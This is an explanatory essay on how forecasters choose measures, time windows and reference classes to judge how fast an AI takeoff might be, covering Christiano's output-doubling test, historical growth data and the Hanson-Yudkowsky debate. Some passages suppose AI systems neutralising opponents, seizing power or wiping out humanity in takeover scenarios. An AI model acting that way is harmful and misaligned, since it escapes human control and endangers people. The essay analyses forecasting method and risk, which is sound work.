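# Choosing time frames and reference classes for judging the speed of technological takeoff

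## Takeoff speed and the history used to judge it

In forecasts about artificial intelligence, *takeoff* is the period between AI that can do much of human intellectual work and AI, or an economy driven by it, far beyond that level. The shorter the period, the faster the takeoff, but authors measure it differently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI, which substantially exceeds people in virtually every cognitive domain. On his scale, a slow takeoff lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive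 tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), to the point when it could readily automate 100%.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead judged takeoff speed by economic output. He called a takeoff slow if output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would feel like an upheaval to almost anyone living through it, and it could well count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

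Takeoff speed is separate from *timelines*, which concern when AI reaches the starting threshold. A forecaster can expect human-level AI within a few years and still expect a long, gradual takeoff after that.

### Why the speed matters

According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would be reasonably safe because people would have time to coordinate and to work out how to keep AI aligned with human aims. A fast takeoff removes that time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so a government that starts building them after the acceleration begins may finish too late. Some defences are also harder to speed up than the threats they protect against. AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus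 spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes two further effects of faster progress. Each new model is a bigger jump from the last, so society has fewer intermediate systems to learn from before the powerful ones arrive. The gap between a leading developer and a rival a few months behind also widens. If progress ran at ten times its present pace, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the present rate.

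Simply assuming a fast takeoff is still not safe. Chan and colleagues list drawbacks of doing so, including delayed benefits and the abuse of emergency powers, for instance by a government that slows every company except one it favours. Sarma and colleagues argue that planners should prepare for any plausible and consequential scenario without waiting for agreement on its probability. That seems right for contingency plans, which take few resources to draw up. It's less helpful for deciding whether to halt a data centre, where the odds of a fast takeoff matter a good deal.

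### Why forecasters turn to history

Nobody has observed a takeoff, so forecasters have to reason from the mechanism that would drive one, from the history of similar developments, or, in most cases, from both.

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems take over more of the research and development that produces AI. This amounts to a larger and faster research workforce, which builds better systems that enlarge the workforce again. AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, but Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion. They also grant that older technologies had feedback loops, since better chips run better chip-design tools. The AI loop may differ because AI systems might come to do nearly all of the research behind their successors, while engineers with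 better design tools still design the chips themselves.

Four frictions work against the loop. Research has diminishing returns as the easy discoveries run out. Computing power for experiments or data for training may grow too slowly. Some tasks may resist automation. Some steps also take time, especially training runs, which can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues say that they have no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, and no direct evidence on how much slow processes would delay progress. For diminishing returns, they have estimates from earlier AI research and the record of computer hardware, farming and drug development, where steady progress took ever more researchers. A forecast that starts from the mechanism therefore still relies on history.

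The essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines whether economic growth over the next several centuries will hold steady, increase radically or fall back toward zero, partly by looking at the long-run history of growth. Sarma and colleagues doubt this sort of exercise, arguing that human-level general-purpose AI has no precedent and that historical analogies are therefore of limited value. That is a fair warning about predicting what such a system would be like, but the past is a rather better guide to how often research speeds up, how long booms last and how growth curves end.

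### Terms for reasoning from past cases

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the current one. For someone planning a new kitchen, it might be the last twenty kitchens that the same builder fitted. Taking the *outside view* means forecasting from how those cases went, so if the typical kitchen ran six weeks late, the planner would expect this one to run six weeks late too. Taking the *inside view* means forecasting from the details of the current case, here by adding up the days for the plumber, the tiler and the electrician. For takeoff, an outside view might start from how quickly earlier technologies improved, and an inside view from the research loop and what slows it down.

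People also use "outside view" loosely to mean expert surveys, or a hunch that a claim sounds too strange to be true. Those may deserve some weight, but they lack the counted class of similar cases that gives the method its force.

The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in the reference class, and it always needs a denominator. In a hypothetical class of 30 technologies, each with a 50-year record, suppose 3 made a sudden jump in performance. The base rate is 10% per technology. It is also 0.2% per technology per year, because the records add up to 1,500 technology-years. A forecaster who treats the 10% as an annual chance overstates it by a factor of fifty.

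### Terms for growth

*Doubling time* is how long a quantity takes to double at a given growth rate. For growth of $g$ per year it is $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$, so a quantity growing 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and one growing 10% a year doubles in a little over 7.

Most of the argument about takeoff concerns whether the doubling time stays put, shrinks or stretches. Ord sets out a standard equation for this, in which $A$ is some measure of AI capability and its rate of increase depends on its present level:

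$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

When $r = 1$, growth is *exponential* and the doubling time is constant, as with savings at a fixed interest rate. Exponential growth can be slower than the word suggests. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a sceptical paper on runaway machine intelligence, Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. A quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years.

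With $r$ above 1, growth is *hyperbolic*: each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes eight years, the second four and the third two, infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad discusses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to actually become infinite. The usual reading is that a hyperbola may fit well for a while, but something outside the model takes over before that date. Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without going to infinity at a finite date, so a shrinking doubling time is not enough to show that growth is hyperbolic.

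*Sigmoid* growth, the S-curve, speeds up and then levels off, as a population of rabbits does on an island with limited grass. One common version adds a ceiling $K$ to the exponential:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

The term in brackets explains why S-curves surprise people. The percentage growth rate is still 99% of its original value when the quantity is at 1% of its ceiling, 90% when it is at 10%, and 50% when it is halfway there. A forecaster whose data stop at 10% of the ceiling will have great trouble telling the S-curve from a plain exponential, especially if the data are noisy.

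Thorstad's main example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model fitted a hyperbola to population growth, which implied an infinite population by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that the total would instead flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that anyone who predicts an explosion has to show that rapid growth will last through many orders of magnitude, not just that it is happening now.

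Ord would accept that curves flatten, but he argues that if the plateau is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a hyperbola could be a good guide to nearly the whole range of capability that anyone cares about, even if it holds only for a short time. The two positions are mathematically compatible. They differ on how high the plateau is, and the early part of a curve contains very little information about that.

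### One series, several doubling times

The choice of start and end dates for the data can matter more than the choice of curve. For example, in an invented series, output starts at 100, grows 2% a year for 50 years to reach 269, then grows 10% a year for 5 years to reach 433. Five forecasters each calculate the average growth rate over a different period and project it 20 years ahead.

| Data used | Average growth per year | Doubling time | Projected output after 20 more years |
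|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 years | 2.0% | 35 years | 644 |
| All 55 years | 2.7% | 26 years | 739 |
| Last 20 years | 3.9% | 18 years | 940 |
| Last 10 years | 5.9% | 12 years | 1,371 |
| Last 5 years | 10.0% | 7 years | 2,916 |

Every row is calculated correctly from the same data, yet the highest projection is more than four times the lowest. Using all the data does not solve this problem, because the 2.7% in the second row averages two different regimes, and output did not grow by 2.7% in any single year of the series.

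A forecaster can easily check for this problem by holding the end date fixed, moving the start date, and recalculating the doubling time. If the doubling time barely changes, the choice of period matters little. Here it falls from 26 years to 7 as the window shortens, so a forecaster who reports only one of these numbers should explain the choice of dates.

The check can't show which row is correct. Five years at 10% might be the start of a lasting new rate, the steep middle of an S-curve, a boom that is about to end, or the beginning of hyperbolic growth. To choose among these, the forecaster needs to know something about the cause of the change from evidence outside the series.

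Forecasts based on longer periods of world output can be faster than those based on shorter ones, although the table might suggest the opposite. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, an analysis of estimates of world output over the very long run, found that naively extending the long-term trend would mean massive increases in the growth rate over the coming century, because growth had sped up over time. Growth in the last half-century fell far behind that trend, so a forecaster who looked only at recent decades would expect growth to stay steady.

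### The dispute, and the order of the choices

Critics of fast-takeoff arguments say that proponents pick out rapid episodes and leave out the long, slow trends around them. Proponents reply that those trends come from a world where AI does not do the research that produces better AI, and so are weak evidence about a world where it does. The dispute goes back at least to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

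Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher David Chalmers illustrates the sceptical side. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Chalmers's evidence is "local rather than global" because it supports his growth assumption only at some points in time, while his argument needs the assumption to hold throughout. The same criticism can apply to a slow forecast. Fifty years of 2% growth is also local evidence, and it bears on the next twenty years only if the causes of that growth persist.

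A forecaster who uses history to judge takeoff speed must therefore defend several choices. Their order matters, because someone who chooses the measure last can pick whichever one gives the answer they already wanted.

1. The measure and the threshold: what is supposed to speed up, and which levels start and stop the clock.
2. The reference class: whether AI belongs with past technologies, with economic revolutions, with the evolution of intelligence, or with something else.
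3. The sample of cases: which members of the class to include, and whether their speed was the reason for including them.
4. The period: where the data begin and end, and how far the result moves when those dates do.
5. The curve: exponential, hyperbolic or sigmoid, and whether the data can tell them apart.
6. The case for setting the record aside: whether a new mechanism is strong enough to break the old trend, and what evidence would show it.
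7. The test: how the same choices would have performed on past data, and how to combine the forecasts that survive.

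## Fixing the measure and the threshold before reading the history

Forecasters have to define "fast" before they can count how often past change was fast, and the definition has to fit both the forecast and the past cases. They mostly use one of four measures: the time between two levels of AI capability, the order in which world output completes its doublings, the size of a jump measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, or the amount of progress per calendar year. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a single event was fast.

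### Clock time between two levels

Measuring takeoff on Bostrom's scale, from minutes to centuries, requires a starting level and a finishing level. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting at Planned Obsolescence, finds both hard to define. People use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for quite different systems, and "superintelligence" is vague until someone specifies what it should be able to do. Cotra adds that people who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately have a mild version in mind. Takeoff then looks longer because they start measuring it at a lower level of capability.

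Davidson's forecast shows how much the choice of threshold matters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expects about three years between 20% and 100% automation, then significantly superhuman AI within another year. The same forecast therefore gives a takeoff of three years, less than one year, or up to four years, depending on which milestones mark the start and end.

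The levels in his report for Open Philanthropy also concern what AI "could readily" do, whether or not anyone has put it to work. That distinction can change a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also report that people with similar training, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on terms, so clear definitions won't settle every disagreement.

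### Christiano's output-doubling test

Christiano's test avoids defining AGI at all. Write $Y(t)$ for world output over the year ending at time $t$, and let $s$ be the start of the first one-year interval in which output doubles. Takeoff is slow if, for some $t$,

$$Y(t+4) \ge 2\,Y(t) \quad \text{and} \quad t+4 \le s$$

The second condition requires the four-year doubling to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Without it, the test would be trivial, because in a growing economy any year in which output doubles is part of a four-year period in which output at least doubles.

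Here are two invented economies. Both grew 3% a year until year 0, and both double in year 5.

| Year | Growth, economy A | Output, A | Growth, economy B | Output, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 100 | 3% | 100 |
| 1 | 10% | 110 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 20% | 132 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 25% | 165 | 10% | 117 |
| 4 | 30% | 215 | 30% | 152 |
| 5 | 100% | 429 | 100% | 303 |

Economy A more than doubles in the four years before year 5, so its takeoff is slow. Economy B grows by only about half in those years, so its takeoff is fast. Yet A is ahead of B in every year after the start and ends about 40% larger.

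This is why the label misleads people. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon recalls long assuming that "slow takeoff" meant one that takes more calendar time. A gradual takeoff may well be over sooner, because AI contributes to AI development throughout instead of only near the end. Raemon would prefer the terms "smooth" and "sharp". Christiano knew about this oddity, and the essay he later debated with Yudkowsky has a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress".

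### Has world output ever failed the test?

In the test's general form, a doubling in $n$ years should follow an earlier, complete doubling in $4n$ years or less. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied it to Wikipedia's estimates of gross world product, most of which come from a 1998 dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, AI Impacts worked out how long output had taken to double, then looked for an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long.

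| Doubling | Years taken | Limit for an earlier doubling | Did one occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 6,000 | 24,000 years | Probably not |
| 4000–3000 BC | 1,000 | 4,000 years | No |
| AD 1300–1600 | 300 | 1,200 years | Yes, in the 1,200 years to AD 1200 |

On these data, world output therefore certainly failed the test once, and very likely twice. The likely second failure is the doubling that began in 10,000 BC, roughly when farming started. Records before then are sparse, so AI Impacts extrapolated from the growth they show. Output had taken about 15,000 years to grow by \$0.6 billion. At that pace, the \$1.8 billion needed for a doubling would take 45,000 years, far over the limit.

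The case after 1300 was close. Output did not double in the 1,200 years before 1300, partly because it had fallen since 1100, so the result holds only because output doubled over an earlier 1,200-year stretch. In the Wikipedia series, output rises from 18.5 in AD 1 to 37.4 in 1200, barely a doubling, and other stretches of the same length show only slightly more growth. Estimates of output in Roman times are surely not accurate enough to confirm such a narrow margin. AI Impacts also suggests that a rebound from a decline may be a different kind of event.

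The Industrial Revolution counts as a slow takeoff on this test, and so isn't among the failures, because output had already completed slower doublings before the faster ones.

The early figures behind the two failures appear to combine population estimates with an assumption that output per person hardly changed, so the "economic" doubling of 4000–3000 BC is largely a guess about how many people were alive. Christiano had said his threshold would break any plausible historical precedent. He withdrew that claim when someone pointed him to the AI Impacts result, though he suspected that better data would make the early accelerations look less sharp. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff by this definition at about 30%.

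The factor of four matters too. The 1,000-year doubling followed one of 6,000 years, so it would have passed with a factor of six. The 6,000-year doubling would need a factor of at least 7.5 to pass, given the 45,000-year estimate. Christiano couldn't remember exactly how he chose four, but thought he had probably looked at the same series.

### The objection to output

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of that check, argues that world output is a poor measure of takeoff however good the data are. He cares about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Output growth lags behind the AI capabilities that cause it, because companies have to design and test products, build factories and displace established competitors before a new capability moves the world economy. Seizing political power may take less than that. Cortés conquered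 Mexico in two years, and an AI system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might be able to afford it.

A takeoff's effect on output could overstate or understate its danger. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, profitable but weaker AI gives the world years of warning, yet the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test because slow deployment holds output back until growth leaps from 3% a year to 300%. In another, a government builds a human-level system that costs \$10,000 per hour of thought. The system neutralises its opponents soon afterwards, but its cost delays any economic boom. Output therefore still doubles over four years before it doubles in one, which Christiano's test counts as slow, even though the warning would have come too late.

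GDP is also hard to apply to a world that AI has taken over. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that the GDP framing would probably work if someone could put a dollar value on whatever technologies AIs made for themselves after wiping out humanity.

Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: smaller failures that people can learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread awareness of the risk, progress spread over many projects, and a world that is already strange and changing fast. The more of these conditions hold, the slower the takeoff. He admits that this definition lacks precise criteria. It also makes the historical record much harder to use, because there is no 10,000-year data series for conditions such as risk awareness.

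He uses European empires as a precedent. By 1700, Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The usual starting date for the Industrial Revolution is 1760, and growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. On this reading, the outcome was hard to reverse long before output data showed anything unusual.

One reader replied that the data did show something by 1700, if Kokotajlo looked at the right places. The reader's evidence was annual population growth:

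| Period | United Kingdom | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Kokotajlo answered that 0.14% was not unusual. World output had grown faster than that in several single centuries, and anyone who could hand-pick a region could presumably find longer bursts elsewhere. The reader replied that duration matters. Growth of 0.14% a year doubles a population in 500 years, and over the 6,000 years to AD 1000 it would have multiplied the total about 4,000 times, whereas common estimates are closer to 50. Kokotajlo conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported his case less than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output.

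The reader seems right about the growth rate, but Kokotajlo's worry about hand-picked places still applies. Between 1500 and 1700, growth nearly tripled in the United Kingdom and barely changed in Spain. People look at Britain because they know it industrialised first, which an observer in 1500 did not know. A forecaster can still use the leading country if they choose it using information available at the time, such as which country had the highest output per person.

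Kokotajlo's scenarios show only that the lag could be long. He himself says that the point of no return might come years after growth picks up.

### A 2,000-year jump, for short messages

Jumps in a single technology need a different measure. The size of a jump, in years, is the date when the old trend would have reached the new level minus the date when the technology reached it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* applies this measure to the first Atlantic telegraph cable, which opened in 1858. Until then every message went by ship, and ships were getting faster only slowly. On the old trend, messages would have reached the cable's speed in about the year 3943, so the cable was a jump of 2,085 years.

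That figure holds for a message of 140 characters, a length AI Impacts chose "somewhat arbitrarily". The cable delivered the first word quickly but was extremely slow after that. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and that a ship would have been faster for anything above about 1,400 words. Those numbers imply that the cable sent six words an hour and that a ship crossed in about nine and a half days. If the cable kept up that speed, and 140 characters make about 25 words, delivery times would have been roughly as follows.

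| Message | By cable | By ship | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 4 hours | 9.5 days | Cable, by a factor of 56 |
| 98 words | 16 hours | 9.5 days | Cable, by a factor of 14 |
| 700 words | 4.8 days | 9.5 days | Cable, by a factor of 2 |
| 1,400 words | 9.5 days | 9.5 days | Neither |
| 5,000 words | 34 days | 9.5 days | Ship, by a factor of 3.6 |

The 1858 transatlantic cable would have been a dramatic change for a merchant wiring a price, but a newspaper would still have sent a long report by post. The cable also failed within weeks, and the next working one came eight years later. If we measured the fastest service that customers could rely on all year, we would find no jump in 1858.

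The jump disappears under a broader measure, bandwidth multiplied by distance. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) used this measure and found no apparent jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015, a period that includes both telegraph cables. The page warns of uncorrected errors, but AI Impacts thinks they probably don't affect this conclusion.

Thresholds can also turn steady progress into jumps. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been improving for sixteen years by then, but none of that progress counted towards the Atlantic record until one could fly the whole way. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft, given enough range, would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. The same could happen with AI if automating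 a job has no economic value until a system can do every part of it, because years of gradual improvement would then affect the economy all at once.

### Why smooth progress so far does not settle it

By Christiano's definition, it is too early to say whether takeoff will be slow. The test requires world output to double in four years, and at its recent growth rate of around 3% a year, it would grow by only about 13%. Some observers take the fairly steady rise in AI capability as a sign that a slow takeoff is already under way. Several measures show this rise, including the length of task that models can complete, which the evaluation group METR tracks.

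Rapid progress in AI could make a fast takeoff more likely on this definition, because weaker systems would have less time to spread through the economy and double output before superintelligence arrives. If the first one-year doubling of output were to begin in 2032, a slow takeoff would require a four-year doubling to start by 2028, with growth averaging 19% a year over those four years.

Cotra's preferred measure makes the gap between capability and impact easier to see. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries and robots would make in each calendar year once AI automates the research. A smooth rise in AI's own abilities is compatible with both the classic fast view and the slow view, but the two views differ on physical technology. On the fast view, AI's abilities rise rapidly while physical technology barely changes, then centuries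 of technical progress arrive within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, physical automation has to be part of the feedback loop, so physical technology speeds up visibly before AI can automate all the science.

The gradualists can fairly reply that the older fast-takeoff claims were about capability and were far more extreme. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky spoke of a local jump over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The blogger Scott Alexander later illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, by 1 February. AI has spent years at levels between useless and superhuman, and has already begun to speed up programming and mathematics. Christiano had also expected large revenues and investment before AGI. One reader who reviewed his exchange with Yudkowsky judged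 that Christiano's predictions had done slightly better, although Yudkowsky won their bet on AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Defenders of fast takeoff answer that most of the old argument was about what happens after AI becomes much more capable than it is now. They add that going from barely reasoning to outperforming every mathematician in a few years would still be very fast. Both sides have a point, because they are arguing about different stages of AI progress. The record counts against a leap from a cow's intelligence to a genius's in a month, but it is weak evidence about whether output will double in four years before it doubles in one. A commenter on *Heretical Thoughts on AI* similarly distinguishes a slow takeoff with economic consequences from one without many.

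### Signs of a badly chosen measure

A measure that the forecaster picked after seeing the data is a warning sign. The choice may be innocent, as with the 140 characters, and it is often impossible to tell when someone made it, so a practical check is to recalculate with nearby values. Increasing the message length from 25 words to 1,400 takes the cable from 56 times as fast as a ship to no faster. Raising Christiano's factor from four to six removes one of the two ancient precedents. When a small change reverses the conclusion, the forecaster should report the range and explain why one value fits the question better than the others.

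The measure can also change between the historical case and the forecast. The telegraph's 2,085-year jump was in the delivery time of short messages, and world output passed Christiano's test throughout the nineteenth century, so someone who cites the jump to conclude that AI could make world output explode has switched measures. The same mistake can support slow takeoff, when someone cites the gradual rise of output during the Industrial Revolution to argue that no single AI capability will leap ahead. A moving threshold is harder to spot. A forecaster might use a mild definition of AGI to argue that it is two years away, then a demanding one to argue that superintelligence will follow within weeks. Writing the precedent and the prediction side by side, each with its quantity, starting level and finishing level, usually exposes the switch.

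## Choosing the reference class

After writing down the quantity and its levels, a forecaster can look for past cases to compare with the forecast. But every event belongs to several sets of cases. Suppose the kitchen builder from earlier has fitted 20 kitchens, and a new crew will fit the next one in a Victorian house.

| Class | Kitchens | More than a month late | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kitchens by this builder | 20 | 8 | 40% |
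| In Victorian houses | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| By the new crew | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| In Victorian houses, by the new crew | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The planned kitchen belongs to all four classes. Every count is correct, but the chance of a long delay comes out anywhere between 0% and 80%, depending on the class used. An event belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and nothing about the event determines which class is right. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as a frequency, advised people to use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. A car insurer can do this because it has records for thousands of drivers of nearly every description, but the kitchen planner has only one case in the narrowest class. For takeoff, the narrowest class is AI systems that took over nearly all the research behind their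 successors, and there have been none.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief as well as those who define it as a frequency. If they want their belief to be more than a hunch, they still have to decide which facts about the event to take into account. Hájek thought that stating the condition for every probability solves part of the problem. "40% given this builder" and "80% given a Victorian house" don't contradict each other, but the planner still has to decide which number to act on.

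According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), a forecaster who makes very many predictions at once can use purely statistical tools to reduce the reference class problem efficiently. The same tools can't solve it for an individual case such as takeoff.

### The candidates

Writers on takeoff have used at least seven reference classes. One is the adoption of *general-purpose technologies*, such as steam power and electricity, which are used across the economy.

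| Reference class | Cases | Speed implied for AI | Claimed likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts between growth modes | 2 to 4 | World output doubling every few weeks or months | A sudden, lasting rise in the growth rate of the whole economy |
| Adoption of general-purpose technologies | A handful | Decades | A useful machine that people must fit into their work |
| Records of technical performance | Dozens | Mostly steady progress, with occasional jumps | A technology that engineers improve and can measure |
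| Evolution of human intelligence | 1 | Fast compared with earlier evolution; no figure in years | A modest change to a mind that greatly extends its abilities |
| New ways of producing designs (life, human intelligence) | 2 | A sharp break with the past; no figure in years | A new process that searches for things that work |
| Predictions of a new world | Very many | No takeoff | A belief that everything is about to change |
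| Arrival of a skilled immigrant | Very many | Years, months or weeks | A general-purpose worker who finds a place unaided |

The answers range from a few weeks to never, but the rows don't all measure the same thing. Performance records show how quickly an invention improves and adoption records show how long it takes to spread, so those two rows can both be right.

### Shifts between growth modes

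Hanson's reference class consists of the few occasions when the growth rate of the whole economy jumped and stayed up. His *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) describes human history as a series of *growth modes*, long eras of fairly steady growth, with abrupt switches to farming and then to industry. Those two switches multiplied the growth rate by about 250 and 60. If the next one were similar, he wrote, world output would double in a week to a month. His arithmetic seems slightly off, since dividing his starting doubling time of 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, but either range is far shorter than 15 years.

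He put machine intelligence in this class because it could replace or greatly improve human labour. Wages directly account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so such a machine would affect the whole economy at once. Most inventions have narrower effects. He reckoned that even radical nanotechnology would only cut the cost of manufacturing capital, which made up less than 10% of US output.

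Hanson chose his cases because growth jumped in them, so they can show what a jump looks like but not how likely AI is to cause one. In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, he wrote that over the last few million years "many dozens" of factors affecting growth had come and gone or changed in importance, but growth had risen suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. If "many dozens" means 60, the base rate is 5% per factor. If it means 100, the rate is 3%. A forecast that AI has a 5% chance of causing a jump, which might bring output doublings within weeks, is very different from a forecast that output will double within weeks.

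Hanson used this low rate to argue against the idea that an AI able to redesign its own mind would suddenly overtake the rest of the world. He allowed for a higher chance if research on economic growth identified some factor as unusually powerful. His own argument about wages implies that machines able to do most human work are such a factor. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether AI is an ordinary factor or an extraordinary one, which we can't determine by counting past factors.

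### Slow adoption, and who does the adopting

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, starts with the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712 to pump water out of mines. An observer could have correctly predicted that engines would make horses obsolete, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Factories took more than fifty years to adopt steam widely, and steamships and locomotives took about a century to arrive.

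Most of the delays had practical causes. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a grindstone, so the best way to run a factory with one was to pump water back upstream to a water wheel. The engine also used so much fuel that it paid only where energy was cheap, as at a coal mine, and it was far too heavy to move. Steam engines never became light enough for most farm work, so tractors came only with the internal combustion engine. Railways even increased the number of horses for a while, because horses still carried goods from the station to the door. Electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories because, to get the full benefit, owners had to replace one big engine and its drive shaft with a motor on each machine, then rearrange the whole floor.

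Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so Crawford guesses that AI will take decades. He doesn't expect the result to be small and thinks sustained growth of 10% a year or more is possible.

Several readers objected to the reference class because people had to improve, install and learn to use every machine on Crawford's list, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do that work itself. One reader suggested comparing such an AI to an educated, enterprising immigrant, who finds a place in the economy within years, months or even weeks. Another distinguished tools that assist workers from systems that replace them. Illustrators may spend decades learning to get the most out of Photoshop, but a client can stop hiring illustrators on the day an image generator is good enough. That reader had been looking into decorative capital letters for a website, which could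 have cost thousands of dollars and taken months of correspondence, and gave up on human artists the night image models became adequate.

This is a strong objection, though the immigrant class has its own selection problem. It includes only people who are already educated and enterprising, which makes quick success likely. Another reader doubted that the median immigrant integrates within months. Immigrants also arrive in an economy that already has workplaces and laws for people like them. The reader who proposed the comparison wrote in 2024 that no AI could yet fill that role.

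Crawford's cases are still useful for estimating the parts of adoption that AI can't speed up. A factory conversion might take ten years: seven for design, training, and trial and error, and three for construction and deliveries. If AI did the seven-year part twenty times as fast, the conversion would take about three years and four months. Applying the old record unchanged would badly overestimate this at ten years, and relying on the immigrant comparison might badly underestimate it at a few weeks.

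The choice of start date also matters. One reader asked whether the AI transition began with ChatGPT, with digital computers, or with something nobody has invented yet. Another pointed out that if it began with the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design behind today's language models, 2024 was already year seven. A twenty-year transition would then end in 2037, rather than in 2044 if it had started in 2024.

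### One case from evolution

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the 2008 posts in which Yudkowsky argued from human evolution. By his figure, humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material. Their lineages split only a few million years ago, and the human brain is about four times as large as the chimpanzee's. The gap in ability between the two species is far larger than these differences. He inferred that modest changes to a mind might produce an enormous gain in ability.

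He suggested two ways this could happen. In a *cascade*, each improvement makes the next one possible. Modelling other individuals may have helped our ancestors to model themselves, which supported language, which led to politics, which rewarded cleverness still more. Or there may be a threshold, as with a machine that barely works until someone fits the last gear. He also argued that since a fourfold increase in brain size was enough, the returns to bigger brains can't have diminished very sharply. An AI that spread onto thousands of times as much hardware within minutes might therefore gain a great deal.

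Yudkowsky hedged the analogy heavily. He wrote that he had "a sample size of one" and that natural selection works very differently from human thought. He added that millions of years leave room for a lot of complex adaptation, and that none of this may apply to AI that programmers build.

Hanson replied that a fourfold difference in brain size was far from enough to show that returns don't diminish. He also thought the human case was a misleading guide to whether one AI would leave all others behind. Chimpanzees couldn't acquire the human improvements because useful genes rarely cross between species. People copy one another's ideas, which has limited the lead any innovator gets, and Hanson asked what would stop AIs from copying too. Yudkowsky answered that the AI programs of the time shared very little cognitive content, and that a human couldn't simply install an AI's better software.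 His point about installing software explains why humans might fall behind, but not why rival AIs would.

Another weakness of using the evolution of human intelligence as a reference class is that its time scale can't be applied to AI. By Yudkowsky's figures, hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, doubling roughly every two million. That is fast only compared with earlier evolution. Using it to forecast AI would require a way to convert generations of natural selection into years of engineering, and nobody has one. The human case gives some support to the claim that ability can rise steeply after a small change in design, but it gives no reason to expect that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take a week rather than a decade.

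### Hanson and Yudkowsky on method

The argument over chimpanzees rested on an older one about what comparisons can prove. In *Re: Singularity*, a message to an online discussion list, Hanson (1998) asked Yudkowsky which growth processes he would accept as relevant analogies and suggested several, including the biosphere, the world economy, cities and the domestication of animals. Ten years later, in the post "Outside View of the Singularity", Hanson presented growth modes as the outside view. He told readers to expect excuses for treating the next transition as an exception, like those once given for why the old rules didn't apply to dotcom companies.

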